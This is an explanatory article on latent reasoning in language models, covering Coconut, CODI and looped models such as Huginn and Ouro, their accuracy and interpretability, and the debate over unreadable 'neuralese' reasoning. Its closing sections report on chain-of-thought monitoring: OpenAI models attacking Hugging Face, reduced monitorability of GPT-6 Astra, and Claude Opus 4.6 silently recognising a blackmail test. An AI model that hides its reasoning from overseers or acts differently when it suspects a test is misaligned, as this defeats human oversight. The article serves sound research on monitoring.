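Jahrens and Martinetz suggested passing information from a model's upper layers back to its lower ones. Other researchers had already built models that do this, mostly to improve reasoning or reduce the computation it requires. They call it latent reasoning because the model carries its steps in vectors passed back into the network instead of in written tokens. One design feeds the network's last vector back in as its next input. Another repeats a block of layers several times before the model produces a token.

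A small puzzle helps compare reasoning in words with reasoning in vectors. One-way roads lead from A to B and C, from B to D, from C to E, and from E to F. No road leaves D. Can a traveller who starts at A reach F or G? A model that reasons in words writes down one road at a time. If it writes "A to B" and then "B to D", it has to detect the dead end and start again from C.

### Feeding the last vector back in

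Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In ordinary generation, the software picks a token x_t, and the network's next input is that token's embedding. Coconut adds a latent mode, in which the next input is the final vector from the previous position:

ordinary mode: input_t = e(x_t)

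latent mode: input_t = h_{t−1}.

A special token after the question turns latent mode on, and another turns it off after a fixed number of steps. A classifier that Hao and colleagues trained to decide when to stop worked about as well. In latent mode, the network runs whole passes without reading or writing a token.

In the road puzzle, the first vector could represent both B and C. The network takes that vector as input and produces a second, which could represent D and E. The third could represent F, after which latent mode ends and the model writes "F". The model never has to choose between B and C before following the roads from both. Computer scientists call this breadth-first search. Written reasoning makes this kind of search harder, because the software has to pick either "B" or "C" as the next token.

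Hao and colleagues looked for this pattern in a GPT-2 model they had trained on ProsQA, a set of similar puzzles about invented categories. In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories, which in turn belonged to others. When the researchers ended latent mode after one step and made the model continue in words, it gave its highest probability, 0.33, to the category "lempus". After two steps, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different category, "grimpus". The model's top choice after one step was apparently not final. But a model that is merely unsure also spreads its probability over several answers, so we can't conclude from these probabilities alone that the model was following several routes at once.

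### Repeating a block of layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, repeated layers instead. Their model, Huginn, has eight layers in three parts. The first two layers, P, turn the text x into vectors e. The next four, R, run r times. The last two, C, turn the result into probabilities p for the next token:

e = P(x)

s_0 = random noise

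s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r).

The state s contains a vector for every position in the text, and each round revises all of them. The repeated layers receive e as input again in every round, which helps the state settle into a form that depends on the text rather than on its starting noise. With 32 rounds, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

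In the road puzzle, the first round could mark B and C as reachable, the second D and E, and the third F. This could all happen in the vectors at positions already in the prompt, and the model could then write "F" as its first word.

Ouro, which Lee, McLeish and colleagues later used in their experiments on sleep, repeats its entire stack of layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, write the model with t rounds as

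F^(t) = unembed ∘ M ∘ … ∘ M ∘ embed,

where M is the stack and appears t times. The smaller Ouro has 24 layers and normally runs them four times, for a total of 96.

Ouro can also use fewer rounds for easy tokens. After each round, a small component called a gate gives a probability λ_t of stopping there. Suppose λ is 0.2 after the first round and 0.5 after the second. The probability of having stopped by then is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the developer has set a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after the second round and uses that round's prediction.

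The two designs differ in how long an unwritten chain of steps can get. A looped model writes a token after its last round and starts the next one at the first layer, so the number of layers and rounds limits the chain, however long the text is. Coconut adds a full pass through the model with each vector it feeds back, so more vectors make a longer chain. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, six vectors and the pass that follows them make 84 layers in series.

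### Training still scores tokens

Coconut learns to reason in vectors by starting from written solutions. Hao and colleagues replaced the written steps one at a time, from the beginning. For a solution with three steps, the training text changes like this:

1. Question, step 1, step 2, step 3, answer.
2. Question, vector, step 2, step 3, answer.
3. Question, vector, vector, step 3, answer.
4. Question, vector, vector, vector, answer.

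For arithmetic, they used two vectors in place of each step. The loss covers only the text that remains after the vectors:

L = −Σ_{t after the vectors} log p(x_t | everything before x_t).

Backpropagation sends the errors in the remaining text back through each vector to the pass that produced it, and training adjusts the weights so that the vector is more useful for predicting that text. This loss does not otherwise specify what a vector should contain, and as Hao and colleagues point out, it does not encourage storing the sentence that the vector replaced. This training resembles pre-caching, except that a Coconut vector has no next token of its own to predict.

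The gradual replacement was essential. When Hao and colleagues trained a model on questions, vectors and answers from the start, it solved 14.4% of the problems in GSM8k, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. A model trained to answer immediately, without vectors, solved 16.5%.

A related method, CODI, trains a "student" that reasons in vectors. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the student is trained both to give the right answer and to match some of its vectors to the internal vectors of a "teacher" that writes its reasoning out. These target vectors come from a network that learned to write tokens.

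Looped models need no written solutions, because they can learn from ordinary text. Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a random number of rounds for each training sequence, 32 on average, and applied the next-token loss to the result. To save memory, they sent the errors back through only the last eight rounds. Zhu and colleagues scored Ouro's prediction after every round. At each position, the training loss is

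Σ_t p(t) ℓ^(t) − β H(p),

where ℓ^(t) is the next-token loss if the model stops after round t, p(t) is the gate's probability of stopping there, and H(p) is the entropy of those probabilities. The entropy term rewards the gate for using different numbers of rounds. Without it, the last round would get most of the training, improve the most and attract the gate even more, until the model always used every round.

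So both designs still tie reasoning to the training objective. Coconut's vectors are trained only to make later text more likely. Ouro's training ties the vector to next-token prediction even more closely than an ordinary transformer's does, because the vector has to support a usable prediction at the end of every round. A looped model could also be trained on its last round alone, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) does with its own design, but the training signal would still come from the output.

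### Accuracy and cost

Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with written reasoning and with several controls, all based on GPT-2. Two of the controls went through the same gradual replacement of steps, but with pause tokens or nothing at all where Coconut had vectors:

| Training | Arithmetic (GSM8k) | Category puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
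| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Gradual replacement with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Gradual replacement with nothing | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On the puzzles, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points, but so did the controls that didn't reason in vectors, so nearly all of the gain came from the gradual training. On arithmetic, the vectors helped. Coconut scored ten points more than the model with pause tokens, which add positions but almost no depth. It scored nine points less than written reasoning but used only about a third as many steps, counting both vectors and written tokens. These results are from 2024 and used a small, old model, so they are weak evidence of how the method would compare with the long written reasoning of current systems.

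Looped models have done well at a larger scale. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens and compared the version with 1.4 billion parameters to Qwen3-4B, a conventional base model almost three times its size:

| Test | Ouro, 1.4 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 78.9% | 72.9% |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 74.4% | 77.4% |
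| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 67.4% | 73.2% |

The pattern fits what Zhu and colleagues found in controlled experiments. Looping made a model much better at combining facts but did not increase its capacity to store them, which was about two bits per parameter with or without loops.

The Ouro model in the table saves memory for weights more than it saves computation, because running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic as running five or six billion once. The two models also learned from different data, so the comparison is imperfect. Ouro doesn't replace words with vectors, because Zhu and colleagues later trained versions that also write out long reasoning. The larger of these, with 2.6 billion parameters, scored 76.4% on one set of olympiad problems, slightly above Qwen3-8B's 75.3%. On a 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 64.7%, compared with 73.0% for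 Qwen3-8B.

Extra rounds also bring diminishing returns. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) trained four-layer models that repeat their layers up to 12 times, and found that accuracy roughly followed

accuracy = a log D + b,

where D is the number of layers after repetition. Each doubling of depth adds about the same number of points, so going from 24 layers to 48 helps only as much as going from four to eight did. On simple reasoning tasks, depth from repetition was worth slightly more than depth from new layers.

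*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that repetition also makes a model take longer to produce each token, because each round has to wait for the one before. The usual key-value cache stores separate keys and values for every round, so four rounds need four times the memory. Coconut is also slower to train. Ordinary training processes all the positions in a text at once, but with Coconut, a text with six fed-back vectors needs seven passes, one after another.

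Training looped models can be unstable. Zhu and colleagues began with eight rounds but cut the number to four after seeing sudden jumps in the loss. They also tried reinforcement learning and got no significant gain. They mainly blame the software that generates answers quickly during training, which assumes a fixed number of layers, though always running four rounds didn't help either. Models this small may also have had little left to gain from reinforcement learning.

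### Reading the vectors

Researchers can apply the unembedding matrix to a Coconut vector even though the model never does so in latent mode. Hao and colleagues did this for the first vector in an arithmetic problem and often found numbers that a written solution would have included. Other researchers have found such numbers in CODI's vectors and described them as a hidden scratchpad.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether these patterns depend on latent reasoning. They trained Coconut and CODI alongside a control that used pause tokens instead of feeding vectors back. On arithmetic, the lens showed correct intermediate numbers more often in the control than in CODI. In every model, the order of the vectors matched the order of the written steps much less closely after the first few.

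The evidence for a breadth-first search was no stronger. On the category puzzles, the control with pause tokens showed the same pattern as Coconut, even though it lacked the feedback that was supposed to produce it. Another model fed its vectors back as Coconut does, but was sometimes trained on examples from the wrong stage. It showed the opposite pattern, with less probability on the right categories as it took more steps, yet it still solved 96% of the puzzles.

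*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) tracked how the vectors changed from step to step instead of decoding them into words. Coconut's vectors formed fairly distinct groups. CODI's vectors moved between two regions before the answer, whatever the problem, and the paper suggests that CODI is classifying problems more than working through them. That conclusion may be too strong, because small differences within a region could still determine the answer.

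With looped models, what a lens finds depends heavily on training. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the logit lens to Huginn, Ouro and an ordinary Qwen model on eight prompts, and counted how often the lens's top token was the one the model went on to write:

| Model and place | Match with the written token |
|---|---|
| Huginn, anywhere in the repeated layers | 15–25% |
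| Ouro, in the middle of a round | 1–7% |
| Ouro, at the end of a round | 64–71% |
| Qwen, layers 8 to 40 | At most 9% |

Ouro's training scores a prediction at the end of every round, and the lens can read a prediction at those points. Huginn is trained with a random number of rounds, which puts some pressure on every round to end in something the last layers can use. Training an ordinary transformer puts no such pressure on its middle layers. Looped reasoning is therefore not necessarily harder to read than the middle layers of an ordinary transformer, at least when looking for the next token.

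### Removing and replacing the vectors

Changing the latent steps tests more directly whether they matter. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) disturbed Coconut's vectors and found that the answers changed little. It concludes that the vectors are mostly placeholders that tend to capture superficial clues in the training data, and that the model does its reasoning elsewhere.

Aswal and colleagues found that this is true of some tasks and not of others. They trained each model with its latent steps and then skipped those steps in the test:

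| Model | Puzzles | Puzzles, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut with mixed-up stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause tokens in place of vectors | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut and CODI did just as well on the puzzles without their latent steps, but Coconut lost 28 points on arithmetic. That drop probably exaggerates how much the vectors contribute, because the model was trained with them. Without them, it scored below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got from a model trained to answer immediately. The gap of about nine points between Coconut and the model with pause tokens is a fairer estimate, close to the ten points in the original study.

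Oddly, the model in the third row did better at arithmetic without its latent steps. Its training mixed in some examples from earlier stages, in which the solutions were still written out. With latent mode skipped, it may have gone back to writing out its steps, which would explain why its score is near the 41.9% of a model trained to reason in words.

A model might use its latent steps when it has them and find another way when it doesn't. To test for this, Aswal and colleagues left the steps in place and used activation patching, transplanting vectors from a run on one question into a run on another with a different answer. They then measured how far the output moved towards the first question's:

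effect = 1 − D_with transplant / D_without,

where D is the difference between the model's output probabilities and those for the first question. A value of 1 means that the transplant fully restored the first answer, and 0 means that it did nothing.

On the puzzles, transplanting the latent vectors had almost no effect, while transplanting the vectors at the prompt had a large one, so the models were evidently solving these puzzles from the prompt. On arithmetic, transplanting all the latent vectors together had the largest effect of any transplant for both Coconut and CODI, even though the prompt still contained the other question. Transplanting single vectors had small effects, so the relevant information seems to be spread over several steps.

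On the puzzles, the best prediction of a latent vector was usually a copy of the previous one. This is hard to reconcile with a search that advances through the puzzle at each step, though a few directions that affected the answer kept changing. On arithmetic, the vectors of Coconut and CODI changed much more from step to step.

Aswal and colleagues therefore reject a simple division between steps a model uses and steps it doesn't. When they multiplied the most influential directions by up to 100, even the puzzle answers changed, and more often than with random directions. This shows that the vectors can influence the answer when amplified enough, but not that they normally do.

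Most of these experiments used the smallest GPT-2, six latent steps and a separate model for each task. Even so, they show that feeding vectors back into a model does not guarantee that it reasons in them. They also show that a model is more likely to use the vectors for arithmetic, where each step depends on the result of the last, than for puzzles it can solve directly from the prompt.

### Efficiency against a readable record

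One argument for latent reasoning is that writing out a chain of thought wastes computation. According to Hao and colleagues, most of the tokens are there for fluency and a few require difficult planning, yet the network spends nearly the same computation on each. Reasoning in vectors can also let a model keep several options open instead of choosing one at each token. Geiping and colleagues hope that vectors will capture kinds of thinking that people find hard to put into words, such as imagining how objects fit together in space.

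The case against reasoning in vectors is that overseers can't read it. Korbak and colleagues based their argument for monitoring the chain of thought on the fact that a transformer has to write down part of any long enough series of steps. A model that passes vectors back to its lower layers doesn't have to write any of them down. Critics call this unreadable reasoning "neuralese".

The dispute became public in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in part of GPT-6 Astra. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki responded to the news by saying that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring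 the chain of thought. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why that figure matters. Suppose a model has four layers and runs the second and third three times before going on to the fourth. The text goes through eight layers in total: 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. This model raises no more concern about unwritten reasoning than an ordinary one with eight different layers, and developers have been adding layers for years without objections. The concern depends on how much a model can do before it has to write something down, and doubling that amount still leaves long reasoning in the text.

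This argument is good for a model with a few rounds but weaker for later models, because a developer who has learned to train loops can try more of them without making the model larger. That was the main concern of several safety researchers who spoke to Fortune's AI editor. They worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about a precedent that other companies would follow and extend (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report based on other outlets, repeats a claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique. The claim is third-hand, and it doesn't show that either company has used the technique.

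There are also obstacles to looping without limit. Astral Codex Ten points out that more computation per token leaves less money for tokens, so some written reasoning may remain the best use of a budget. It also argues that models learn to reason in words partly from human text, which contains no examples of reasoning in vectors. Coconut failed without written solutions to start from, and Zhu and colleagues had trouble with eight rounds. Both results support this argument, but neither shows that a company with far more resources would fail.

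Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the chains of thought of OpenAI's models was one of the few ways to reconstruct how they had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Mint's opinion column *Caution* says OpenAI reported that it was less able to monitor Astra than the previous model. This doesn't show that looping caused the decrease. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture, and models can already leave steps out of their chains of thought when they can complete those steps in a single pass.

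Another reply is that tools for reading internal vectors could replace some of what overseers lose when a model stops reasoning in words. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one such tool, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. One network turns a vector into an English description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both networks for an accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 in a blackmail test, the descriptions included the idea that someone had constructed the scenario to manipulate the model, which the model never mentioned in its written reasoning. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognised it was being tested, though the model hardly ever said so.

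The tool can therefore find things that written reasoning leaves out, which matters for ordinary models too. But a description can help to rebuild a vector and still be wrong about what the vector does. Aswal and colleagues warn that this risk is greater with latent reasoning, where an overseer might find a plausible series of steps in the vectors and miss the computation that decided the answer. They recommend testing any such interpretation by changing the vectors, which is much slower than reading a log. Anthropic could also compare the descriptions with the reasoning Opus 4.6 wrote, which would be impossible with a model that reasoned only in vectors.
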